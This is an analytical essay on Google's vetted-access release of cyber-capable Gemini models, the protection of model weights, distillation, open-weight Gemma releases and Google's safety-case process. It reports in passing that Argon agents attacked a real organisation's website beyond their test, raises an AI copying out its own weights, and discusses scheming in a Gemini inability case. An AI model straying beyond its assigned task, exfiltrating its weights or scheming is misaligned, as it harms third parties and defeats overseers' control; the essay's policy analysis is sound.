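In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Markus Anderljung, Julian Hazell and Moritz von Knebel argue that restricting an AI capability is warranted when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and there is a targeted way to restrict it. Restrictions also take the capability away from people who would have used it well, which they call the misuse–use tradeoff. Society can often intervene at a different step between the AI system and the eventual harm. For example, a bank can block a fraudulent payment no matter who wrote the email that prompted it.

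"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" discusses restricting access to AI that can predict new toxins, create harmful images or automate spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient). Limiting access to legitimate users is much easier for some of these capabilities than for others. Few people need to predict toxins, and most of them work for laboratories that can vouch for them. But almost everyone has an honest use for a model that writes convincing emails.

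Finding and exploiting software flaws can cause severe harm, police struggle to arrest hackers in countries that will not cooperate, and Google's filters miss some attacks. But any organisation that runs software benefits when someone looks for flaws in it, so a total block would also prevent useful work. Many of the people who do this work belong to security teams that Google can identify.

A hypothetical example shows how much targeting matters. Suppose open access to a model would bring defenders $1 billion of benefit a year and cause $600 million of harm. Suppose also that vetting would prevent 80% of the harm but lose 30% of the benefit by excluding some honest users.

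| Policy (all figures invented) | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net gain over open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | $480 million | $300 million | $180 million |
| Nobody | $600 million | $1,000 million | −$400 million |

In this example, vetting is better than open access, and open access is better than blocking everyone. If vetting excluded half of the benefit instead of 30%, it would be slightly worse than open access. So the case for vetted access depends heavily on how many honest users it leaves out.

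OpenAI takes a similar view of cybersecurity. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive uses. So besides training its models to behave safely, OpenAI tries to control who can use a capability and how.

### From a July pilot to the Fairwind Program

Google began with a smaller restricted release, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which specialises in finding and fixing software flaws. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the model on 21 July 2026 and limited access to governments and trusted partners. Google security leaders Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn said this would give frontline defenders "a head start in finding and fixing critical vulnerabilities", according to Quartz (2026).

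In a test on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, the cyber model found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the 55 were flaws that no other model had found, but the ordinary Gemini model already had most of the cyber model's ability. Google ran its more demanding tests of the cyber model without safeguards, so ordinary users may get less help than those results suggest. Lifting the safeguards could help a defender as much as providing the better model.

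The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program had more than 650 partners, and argued that defenders need an "adaptation window" to prepare before attackers have similar tools. The program serves government agencies, critical infrastructure operators and technology companies, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority defenders.

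Some of these partners get exclusive access to Google's cyber models. The first in the program was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. These partners can use the models in CodeMender, an agent that looks for flaws in code and helps fix them. In July, Google configured CodeMender to call the cyber model up to five times before producing a report. Partners could build similar software themselves, but many hospitals would struggle to.

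### Getting in, and staying in

An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team, and must become a Cloud customer if it isn't one already. Google then runs a background check. Once admitted, the organisation must follow rules about who can use the model and for what.

| Google's requirement | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|
| Background check on the organisation's security history and ethical record | Criminals apply through a front company |
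| Separate logins with phishing-resistant authentication | An outsider steals a password |
| Access only for internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams | Staff with no need for the model use it carelessly |
| Records of which employees use the model and how | An insider misuses it unnoticed |
| No sharing, redistribution or resale | Unvetted people obtain access from a partner |

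Phishing-resistant authentication requires something a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out how a real intruder could get in.

Partners may use the models for certain tasks that would also help an attacker, including simulating an authorised attack, analysing malware, and reverse engineering. The work must be for defence or academic research.

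Google vets the organisation, then relies on it to choose the right employees and keep track of them. This is practical because an employer knows its staff much better than Google does, but it also makes the program's safeguards depend on how careful each partner is. A bank with strict internal controls and a small agency with one overworked administrator may sign the same terms but apply them very differently.

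### The releases of Argon and Carbon

Google used the program for its two most capable models that autumn. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted defenders first, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. These defenders and Google's internal teams got a version without cyber guardrails. Google said it was still using feedback from early testers to adjust the guardrails for everyone else. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

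| Date in 2026 | Model | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Fairwind partners |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders, without cyber guardrails |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, starting with paying users |
| Late October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Vetted defenders |
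| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | AI Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses |

Carbon is no longer reserved for vetted defenders. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the restriction lasted about two weeks. AI Ultra subscribers, whose plans start at $100 a month in the US, can use Carbon in the Gemini app, Google Search and Antigravity, Google's coding platform. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) also lists scientists among Carbon's intended users.

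Google also has Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a version with enhanced cybersecurity abilities. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google offered this version and CodeMender to Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure. Members of the public who pay for Carbon therefore don't get everything that vetted defenders can.

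Vetted defenders got access to Argon 13 days before other customers. They still have an advantage now, because the version released to other customers has cyber guardrails, and vetted teams can ask for help that it should refuse. Google's safety report lists trusted access among Argon's safeguards, alongside training, monitoring and account enforcement. Trusted access can serve as a safeguard because it lets Google set stricter public filters without blocking the defenders who would be most affected by false alarms.

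Charging for access is a much weaker safeguard than vetting. A subscription gives Google a payment method and makes it more expensive to open a new account after a ban. However, $100 a month would not deter a criminal group that hopes to extort millions, and the payment doesn't show what the customer intends to do.

Fairwind also covers only cyber defence, although Google could not rule out that Argon had reached its biological threshold. The program doesn't help a vaccine researcher whose questions trigger the biological safeguards. Google has a reason to move more slowly in biology, because biological help that reached the wrong person even once could do more damage, and defenders have fewer urgent flaws to fix. But a biologist at an established laboratory is at least as easy to identify as a security analyst, so the same reasoning supports similar access for some biological work.

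### A few trusted testers

Besides Fairwind, Google DeepMind can make a low-risk release to a few trusted testers without first completing a full assessment. The assessors sensibly assume the worst about what the untested model can do, then ask whether the people receiving it could plausibly use it to cause severe harm. Developers need some such exception because outsiders cannot help test a model if the developer must finish testing it before sharing it.

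The number of organisations in an early test matters because each one adds risk. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model or letting an attacker use it during the test. If five organisations take part and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.5%. With 650 organisations, it is 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰, or about 48%. A level of trust in each partner that justifies an early test with five organisations would therefore not justify skipping the assessment for a program the size of Fairwind.

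Removing the guardrails makes the argument even harder to make, because Google can no longer count on refusals to limit the damage. It has to rely on the testers' honesty, their computer security and its own ability to notice misuse. Google published a full safety report on Argon, but the report is dated October, after the first defenders received the model on 30 September. The date does not show when Google finished its tests. It would help if Google stated, for each early release, whether it had completed the full assessment or used the exception.

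### How Anthropic and OpenAI did it

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Google was also a partner, five months before it opened Fairwind.

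OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it restricted to verified participants in its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Participants have to pass identity checks like those banks use for new customers.

These schemes select people differently. Anthropic began with large organisations whose software many others depend on. This spreads the benefit efficiently, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, all customers who install the update get the fix. OpenAI's identity checks can work for a larger and more varied group, but someone's name is weaker evidence of good intentions than their record. Google examines the record through background checks, then lets the organisation choose the individual users.

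Money also affects who can take part. Volunteers who maintain widely used software may have no security budget, so free access can matter more to them than early access. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, while OpenAI offered $10 million in credits. Google's security company Wiz instead runs a program called Scan for Good, which uses Argon to scan critical public infrastructure for dangerous exposures and fixes them at no charge.

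### What can defenders fix in 13 days?

A head start only helps if defenders fix flaws before it ends. They have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it. Google says Argon can find, confirm and patch critical flaws without human help, and Flynn says Google's tools can do such work in minutes. Testing, releasing and installing the patch are much harder to speed up.

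Google's own work illustrates the problem. Argon agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of code in the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system in Rust, a language designed to avoid memory errors. At launch, the rewritten code was still going through audits, tests and review before Google would use it. Zorz also noted that Google did not say whether anyone had patched the flaw in hospital software that Argon found and earlier frontier models missed.

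The next table shows roughly what can be achieved in 13 days. It assumes that organisations install a patch at a steady rate, with half of the remaining unpatched organisations installing it in each period.

| Time for half of organisations to install (invented) | Protected on day 13 if the patch is ready at once | Protected on day 13 if the patch takes five days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 72% | 55% |
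| 30 days | 26% | 17% |
| 90 days | 10% | 6% |

In the middle row, even an instant patch protects only a quarter of organisations. A company that runs its own web service can update it for all its customers in a day, so 13 days may be plenty. But a hospital may have to wait for its supplier, test the update on medical equipment and find a safe time to switch the equipment off.

Patches can create a temporary danger. An attacker can compare the old code with the new code, work out what the flaw was and attack organisations that have not updated. AI makes this comparison faster. If vetted defenders publish hundreds of patches in two weeks, organisations that update slowly could face more known flaws than before.

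Google can reasonably reply that on day 14 attackers get only the public version, which has guardrails, so defenders keep their advantage for as long as the guardrails work. Fairwind partners had also been using Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for four weeks before Argon arrived, which gave them time to set up their systems and fix easier flaws. Partners can also fix the most dangerous flaws first. If a tenth of the flaws would cause most of the damage, two weeks of early access could help a lot.

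Google has not published the evidence needed to settle this. It could report how many serious flaws partners found and patched before each public release, counting only those whose patches customers had installed by then. That total would be far more informative than the number of partners, and Google could publish it without naming the software. Until it does, the 13 days are easier to defend as time to adjust the public guardrails than as time to make the world's software safe.

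### How vetting can fail

Security Arsenal, a cybersecurity company's blog, calls this kind of restriction "a policy control, not a technical guarantee". The model still has the dangerous capability, and Google trusts the vetted users not to misuse it.

Background checks will admit some criminals and reject some legitimate defenders. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, of which ten are fronts for criminals and the rest are defenders. A check that catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly rejects 5% of the defenders would admit one front and turn away about 50 defenders. A stricter check might catch the last front, but it would turn away more defenders. The front that got in wouldn't need a jailbreak, because Google would already have removed the cyber guardrails.

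An honest partner can also lose control of its access. Strong authentication stops an attacker who has stolen a password, but it may not stop one who takes over an employee's computer after login. Another risk is a disgruntled member of the security team who has permission to use the model and knows how its use is recorded.

A request's purpose may be unclear even when the user is who they say they are. Partners may simulate attacks that the target has authorised, but Google cannot easily tell from a request whether it has. This problem is especially awkward with governments, which are among the main beneficiaries. Many states both defend their own networks and break into other countries' networks, sometimes with staff from the same agencies. A rule limiting them to defence is hard to enforce when their work is secret.

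Vetting users does not ensure that an AI agent will stay within its assigned task either. In the outside experiment described earlier, Argon agents attacked a real organisation's website while the API's safeguards were switched on. A trustworthy analyst could assign a similar agent to test one system and find that it had moved on to another. With fewer guardrails, it is more important to confine the agent to a closed network and limit its tools.

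These failures weaken the case for vetted access but don't defeat it. Infiltrating a hospital's security team is much harder than opening a consumer account, and Google can investigate a few hundred organisations far more closely than hundreds of millions of people. Google can also cut off a partner at once, but this is useful only if it looks for misuse itself instead of relying only on the partner's records. Organisations with secrets to protect may object to such monitoring.

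### Who is left out

TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that most organisations could not use the July pilot and that Google had not published how it chose partners. Google now describes its priorities and checks, but applicants still cannot tell exactly what record they need.

Some of the rules that make the program safer also make it less fair. A small company that relies on an outside security consultant could not simply pass its access to the consultant under Google's terms. A new company has little security history for Google to examine, even if its founders are excellent. Independent researchers have found many serious software flaws, but a program built around organisations and Cloud accounts suits them badly. They could try to join through a university, since the terms allow academic research.

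Google's checks also put poorer countries at a disadvantage. Google has not excluded these countries, but the checks favour organisations with established security teams, good documentation and a relationship with Google Cloud. Japan's agencies and banks have all of these, while a small country's only electricity company may have none. Attackers can then target the places where defences have improved least.

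The strongest reply is that many people share the same software. When a Fairwind partner fixes a flaw in a popular browser, a shop owner who has never heard of the program gets the update too. Shared fixes help less with software that a company wrote for itself, or with old equipment whose maker no longer issues updates. Free scanning by Wiz could help some organisations with these systems. Google could help more of them by letting national cyber emergency teams and vetted non-profits use the models on others' behalf.

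iMagazine's *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), a Polish opinion column, raises a different objection, that governments with access are handing a technology company the keys to their infrastructure because they have no alternative. The worry is reasonable, because an agency that relies on Google's model to find flaws in its systems gives Google knowledge of those flaws, and Google could later change its prices or access rules. A government can reduce this dependence by using more than one supplier and keeping enough skilled staff to check the results. Refusing the tools would make it less dependent on Google but more exposed to attackers who have their own.

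### Safety or marketing?

Withholding a model attracts attention and suggests that the model is good. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, opened with the news that Google was keeping its most powerful model from the public for now. The restricted models also bring important customers to Google Cloud. Quartz cited CNBC's view that the July release put Google in a position to narrow Anthropic's lead in automated code defence.

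The danger can be real even if restricting access benefits Google commercially. Google's tests gave it good reason to say it could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber threshold, and outside tests of rival models have also found that the best ones can carry out long attacks. Restricting a model also reduces sales, because most customers cannot yet buy access. However, two weeks of lost sales is a small loss compared with the value of so much publicity, so the delay is weak evidence of Google's motives. Holding a model back for months while competitors sold theirs would be stronger evidence of a company's motives.

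Whether the restriction works matters more than Google's motive for it. Google could best answer the suspicion that it restricts access mainly for publicity by publishing its selection criteria, the number of serious flaws fixed and the number of partners whose access it has withdrawn. A restriction designed mainly for publicity would be unlikely to look impressive on all three.

### How soon rivals offer the same ability

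Restricting a model also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. OpenAI followed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview with one of its own a week later. By September, about five months after Anthropic's release, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber had outscored Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws in C and C++ code. Security Arsenal expects such abilities to spread eventually through models whose weights anyone can download. It also says that criminals and states already use ordinary models for phishing and writing malware.

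Defenders can keep their advantage even after a rival catches up with Google. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reserve their least restricted cyber models for vetted users, an attacker gains only two more companies to try to deceive. The advantage ends when any developer releases a similar ability without effective safeguards. Google's lead over that developer therefore matters more than its lead over Anthropic, but nobody can measure that lead accurately in advance.

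A five-month lead would give defenders a realistic chance to repair widely used software, provided they got the model at the start and had the staff to install the fixes. The lead would help much less if Google spent most of it choosing partners. Google should therefore admit defenders as soon as it can check them properly, and keep the stricter public safeguards for as long as they deny attackers something they cannot get elsewhere.

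All of this assumes that vetted users reach the model through Google's servers, where Google can close a partner's account after a single bad report. If someone had copied the model's weights, Google could not cut off their access.

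## Keeping the model weights from being stolen or copied

Google can enforce its limits on a model only while the model runs on Google's computers. A thief who copies the weights escapes Google's filters and account bans, and can remove the model's refusals by training it a little further. Google cannot recall stolen weights the way it can fix a jailbreak after finding it.

Running a stolen model is cheap. RAND (2024) put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate a billion tokens for under $5,000. Training Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND cites past leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral, and counts at least one of the leaked models among the best of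 its time.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They then defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each level should stop. A level also includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
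|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
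| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in use |

Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. For example, encrypting the weights well does little to prevent theft if an engineer has left a second copy on a less secure server.

The experts agreed on most of the lower levels but argued about the higher ones, including whether to limit how fast data can leave. Leading models take up terabytes, so a slow connection would delay a thief. Copying two terabytes takes about half an hour at a gigabyte per second and 23 days at a megabyte per second. But a popular service has to send a lot of data. If 100,000 people each receive 500 bytes of text per second, the total is 50 megabytes per second, enough to copy out two terabytes of weights in 11 hours. A limit therefore works much better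 on a storage system that few people use than on the whole public service.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in 2026, begins to turn that goal into requirements for AI data centres. Some of the necessary changes could take years, so a developer that waits until its model needs SL5 will be too late.

### What Google recommends for each threshold

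Google uses RAND's security levels as goals but does not commit to the measures RAND lists. For each CCL, it recommends a minimum level that it thinks all frontier developers should apply, and it says its own security may often exceed that minimum.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | 2 | 2+ |
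| AI research acceleration | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI research automation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

"Security Level 2+" is Google's own addition. It starts from SL2, which leaves out insider threats, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. According to Google DeepMind, the extra measures may include:

- teams that look for insider threats, with background checks and identity checks for staff who have sensitive access
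- checks of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, which are isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries
- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

RAND's SL3 is meant to stop much the same people as Level 2+, but with different protections. Google says its Level 3 may add measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Level 2+ relies more on hiring trustworthy people and noticing when something goes wrong, so a trusted employee could probably steal the weights more easily at Level 2+ than at Level 3.

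Google gives a separate reason for each recommendation. For CBRN weapons, it accepts that a leak could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but it expects the model to be most helpful to people with low to medium resources, who are unlikely to be able to steal it. This argument has a serious gap, because the thief and the attacker may be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could post them online, and a poorly resourced attacker would then only have to buy or download them.

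For cyberattacks, Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends only 2+, because defenders can use AI too and society can adapt, so it thinks the harm stronger security would do to innovation is probably not justified. That reasoning depends on defenders having time to act. A state that stole the weights of a model like Gemini 4 Argon would get the model's abilities without cyber guardrails, perhaps as early as the vetted defenders did. For manipulation, Google argues that the harm would develop slowly enough for society to respond.

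Google wants more protection for AI that speeds up research, because a thief could use it to build even more powerful models. It recommends no more than Level 3 because it expects the speed-up to depend on a company's tools and working methods as well as its models, and a thief would not get those from the weights alone. For AI that fully automates research, Google recommends Level 4 despite the cost, because anyone with that model and enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond the other thresholds. Google says this could be catastrophic without an effective defence.

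The recommendations have become more specific over time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had its own scale from 0 to 4, and at the top level people would generally have no access to the weights, but it did not match its levels to thresholds. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) assigned a RAND level to each misuse threshold. Version 3.1 raised the levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and extended the protection to unauthorised changes, such as someone secretly retraining a model to drop its refusals.

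The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher standard, especially for insider threats. Google may already go further in practice. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rates security at frontier AI companies as broadly SL3, which should stop most criminals but is not designed to stop states.

### People who already have access

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company could not secure the weights unless it cut that number to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

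If each person with access had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 9.5% with 1,000 people and 0.3% with 30. But researchers need to work with the weights, so cutting access this sharply could slow a company's progress. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting people use the weights through software that makes them hard to copy. The same controls would help against an AI model that tried to copy out its own weights, a risk that Google also mentions.

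Google treats misuse of its models by staff separately from theft, and relies on its existing background checks and access restrictions to prevent such misuse. The distinction is reasonable because Google can record an employee's request to an internal model for exploit code, but can't do so if the employee takes the weights and runs them elsewhere. But these records only help if someone checks them, and staff may have access to versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets. The separate treatment would be easier to justify if Google also monitored internal requests for the most dangerous kinds of help.

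### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The technique is common and often legitimate, as when a company uses its own large model to train a small one that is cheaper to run. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attack routes, but the experts were very uncertain about how well attacks specific to AI would work.

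In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from models including versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. MiniMax allegedly used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model.

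According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across many providers and used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Limiting access to paying users is therefore a weak barrier to distillation, as it already is to criminals.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, but the published evidence is too limited to confirm this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese laboratories, and that neither its disclosure nor the agencies' measures how much distillation matters across China's AI sector.

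The amount of data also does not show how much distillation helped. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, but a small set of excellent examples can matter a lot in the later stages of training. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August 2025, months after R1, so they could have helped with later versions but not with the original R1. The advisory is good evidence of large-scale distillation, but much weaker evidence of how far behind these companies would be without it.

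The dangerous capabilities a rival can copy through distillation depend on which of Gemini's answers it can collect. If Gemini refuses to help with a biological weapon, the rival can't use those refusals to train its own model to make one. But Gemini has to help with ordinary programming and reasoning, which are also useful in cyberattacks. The rival then decides what safeguards, if any, to put on its own model. Vetted partners get answers that the public model would refuse to give, so Google's ban on sharing their access protects against distillation as well as direct misuse.

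The agencies recommend that companies watch for unusual accounts, share information with each other and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure could harm innocent users, who may rely on a deliberately worse answer without knowing it. A refusal would at least let them look for help elsewhere. Google should therefore alter answers only when it has strong evidence against an account, and never for questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

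Knowledge of how to build better models can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge exists in code, documents and people's heads, so a company cannot secure it like a single file. A short conversation may be enough to pass some of it on. Even perfect protection of Gemini's weights would therefore only delay a capable rival.

### Models that anyone can download

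Google also releases open-weight models, called Gemma, which anyone can download, run on their own hardware and train further. This helps researchers and small companies, and it lets a hospital use a model without sending patient records to Google. But Google cannot monitor how people use these models or withdraw them later.

Google's framework has no separate procedure for Gemma and applies mainly to frontier models. To decide whether a model behind the frontier needs a full assessment, Google may use the same quick checks it uses for updates. If a Gemma model is below every threshold, the framework does not prevent Google from releasing its weights.

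This check is a sensible way to avoid testing every small model in full, but it is optional, and open release leaves less room for error. Users can train Gemma on specialised material that Google never gave it, so it can gain abilities after release. Google should test an open model after fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks, as a capable attacker would.

Version 3.1 also allows Google to openly release the weights of a model that has reached a threshold. Google can accept less security than it recommends if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google does not say how it would weigh the two. The clause covers every threshold, including the one for automating AI research, for which Google otherwise recommends Level 4.

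The clause replaces only the security requirement. Before releasing a model at a misuse threshold, Google must also find that its other safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. That would be hard to show for open weights, since users can remove the model's refusals and Google can't monitor what they do with it. Google could most plausibly show it if equally capable open models already existed, because another would add little danger.

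### How much time restrictions can buy

Other developers' open models limit how long Google's restrictions are useful. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the best closed ones. There is no precise figure for the gap in dangerous abilities, which could differ between hacking and biology. Among closed models, Google took about five months to catch up with Anthropic on one hacking benchmark, which gives a rough idea of the pace. Three to twelve months is a reasonable guess for open models, but Google should plan for the lower end.

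Suppose that every three months, half of the organisations still unprotected against a flaw install the patch. A three-month lag would then give 50% of the organisations time to install it, a six-month lag 75%, and a one-year lag 94%. If defenders needed the first two months of a six-month lag to find the flaw and write the patch, the 75% would fall to 60%.

Biology has no equivalent of a quick software update. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a sudden jump in biological capability is plausible within six to twelve months, and that detection and countermeasures take longer to scale up there. A few months' delay therefore helps less in biology unless governments use it to prepare, for example by improving disease surveillance.

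### Does security work only if everyone adopts it?

Google says its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole frontier AI field applies them. The argument has some merit, because a thief can choose the least protected company. Suppose Google and four other companies have equally capable models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one model leaks is 41%. If Google alone cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 35%. If all five companies do so, it falls to 5%.

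If only Google's model has a certain dangerous ability, cutting the risk of theft from 10% to 1% prevents nine-tenths of the expected leaks of that ability, whatever other companies do. The argument that one company's security does little unless others match it is therefore weakest for the newest and most dangerous models, which the highest security levels are meant for.

Critics can also object that the argument gives every company an excuse to do less. Google may depart from its recommended security level if its security matches what others apply to similar models. If its competitors followed the same rule, none of them would have to improve. Google has also made one exception easier to use. In version 2.0, it said that it might lower a recommendation if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has instead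 referred to similar public models with weaker security, so a competitor's weaker security can count as a reason for less protection even without evidence that its model is harmless.

In Google's defence, it raised the standard for misuse thresholds in 2026 without waiting for everyone else to agree. Stronger security is a burden, and a company that took it on alone could lose ground to less careful rivals. Industry-wide agreement also looks distant. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and none of the six Chinese companies in the US advisory is among them.

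Google's argument supports pushing for common rules, but it is a poor reason to protect a leading model less well until those rules exist. Google could answer this objection by promising to meet its recommended security levels whenever its model is clearly ahead of what others offer, and by letting an outside auditor confirm that it has.

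## How Google decides to release a model, and who checks

After testing a model and building its safeguards, Google has to decide whether people outside the company may use it. Version 3.1 of its framework sets out the steps. Google carries out nearly all of them itself, although outside testers and governments now check parts of the process, and parts are subject to legal requirements.

### From test result to approval

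What Google must do depends on what the capability assessment found.

| Finding for a misuse danger | Required before a general release |
|---|---|
| Below every threshold | Nothing more, because Google deems the risk acceptable |
| Alert threshold reached, but not the CCL | An analysis of how close the model is, and a response plan |
| TCL reached | Safeguards, a residual risk assessment and internal approval |
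| CCL reached | The same as for a TCL, plus a safety case |

In the last two cases, Google must also judge that the weights are secure enough.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro under the lighter rules. Because the model had reached no CCL, the company considered it acceptable for release and did not have to make a safety case showing that the model's precautionary safeguards worked. If the tests had missed a dangerous ability, there would have been no safety case to help reveal the mistake.

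Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind lists what its assessors could consider: how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is and how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed, how widely Google will release the model, what rival models offer, and how often people have misused similar models before.

The absence of past attacks is limited evidence that a new model is safe to release. Suppose three years pass without anyone using an AI model in a mass-casualty attack. If such attacks happened at an average rate of one a year, the chance of three years without one would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%. So three years without an attack cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of almost one a year. That record would also come from weaker models than the one awaiting release.

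Google's assessors must find that safeguards have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, but Google has not put a number on that level. The safeguards should also be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Weighing benefits makes sense, since a model that finds software flaws can prevent harm as well as cause it. But two careful assessors could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release the model, and outsiders would not know whose view Google had followed.

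After release, Google monitors the model and may revise its risk assessment. Staff must send any material change in a safety case back to the internal body that reviews such decisions. Google sets no deadline for this and does not specify what kind of incident would make it withdraw a model.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A safety case sets out a claim, the reasoning behind it and the evidence for each step, so that a reviewer can look for weak points. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes several kinds of argument a developer could use. The two that matter most for misuse are that the model cannot cause the harm and that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent the harm.

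An inability case has two premises, that severe harm of a certain kind requires a particular ability and that the model lacks it. If both are true, the model cannot cause that harm, whatever the user wants and however poor the safeguards are. But the developer may be wrong about which abilities the harm requires, or may have failed to draw out an ability the model has. The case also stops holding when a new model gains the missing ability.

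A safeguard case starts by accepting that the model may be dangerous. It then argues that attackers cannot get enough help from it, which takes more premises:

- the developer has identified the requests that matter
- the safeguards catch those requests
- the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would
- the developer will find and close new jailbreaks quickly
- nobody can steal the weights and avoid the safeguards altogether.

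A safety case can depend mainly on one premise, such as how hard it is to open a new account. Suppose an attacker needs 30 dangerous answers, and each answer carries a 20% chance that Google bans the account. The chance that one account survives all 30 is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. But an attacker who can keep opening new accounts would get all 30 answers and lose about six accounts along the way.

Google requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a CCL. Google can no longer argue that such a model lacks the dangerous capability, so for misuse the safety case has to rest mostly on safeguards and on limiting who gets the model. When Google finds that a model is below the CCL, it is arguing that the model lacks the capability, but it does not have to write up that argument as a safety case. It would be better if Google did, because most of its releases so far have depended on that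 argument.

### Outsiders take a safety case apart

Google has published one inability case in full. In it, Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the combination of stealth and situational awareness needed to cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the case. They had little contact with Google, which clarified the main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper.

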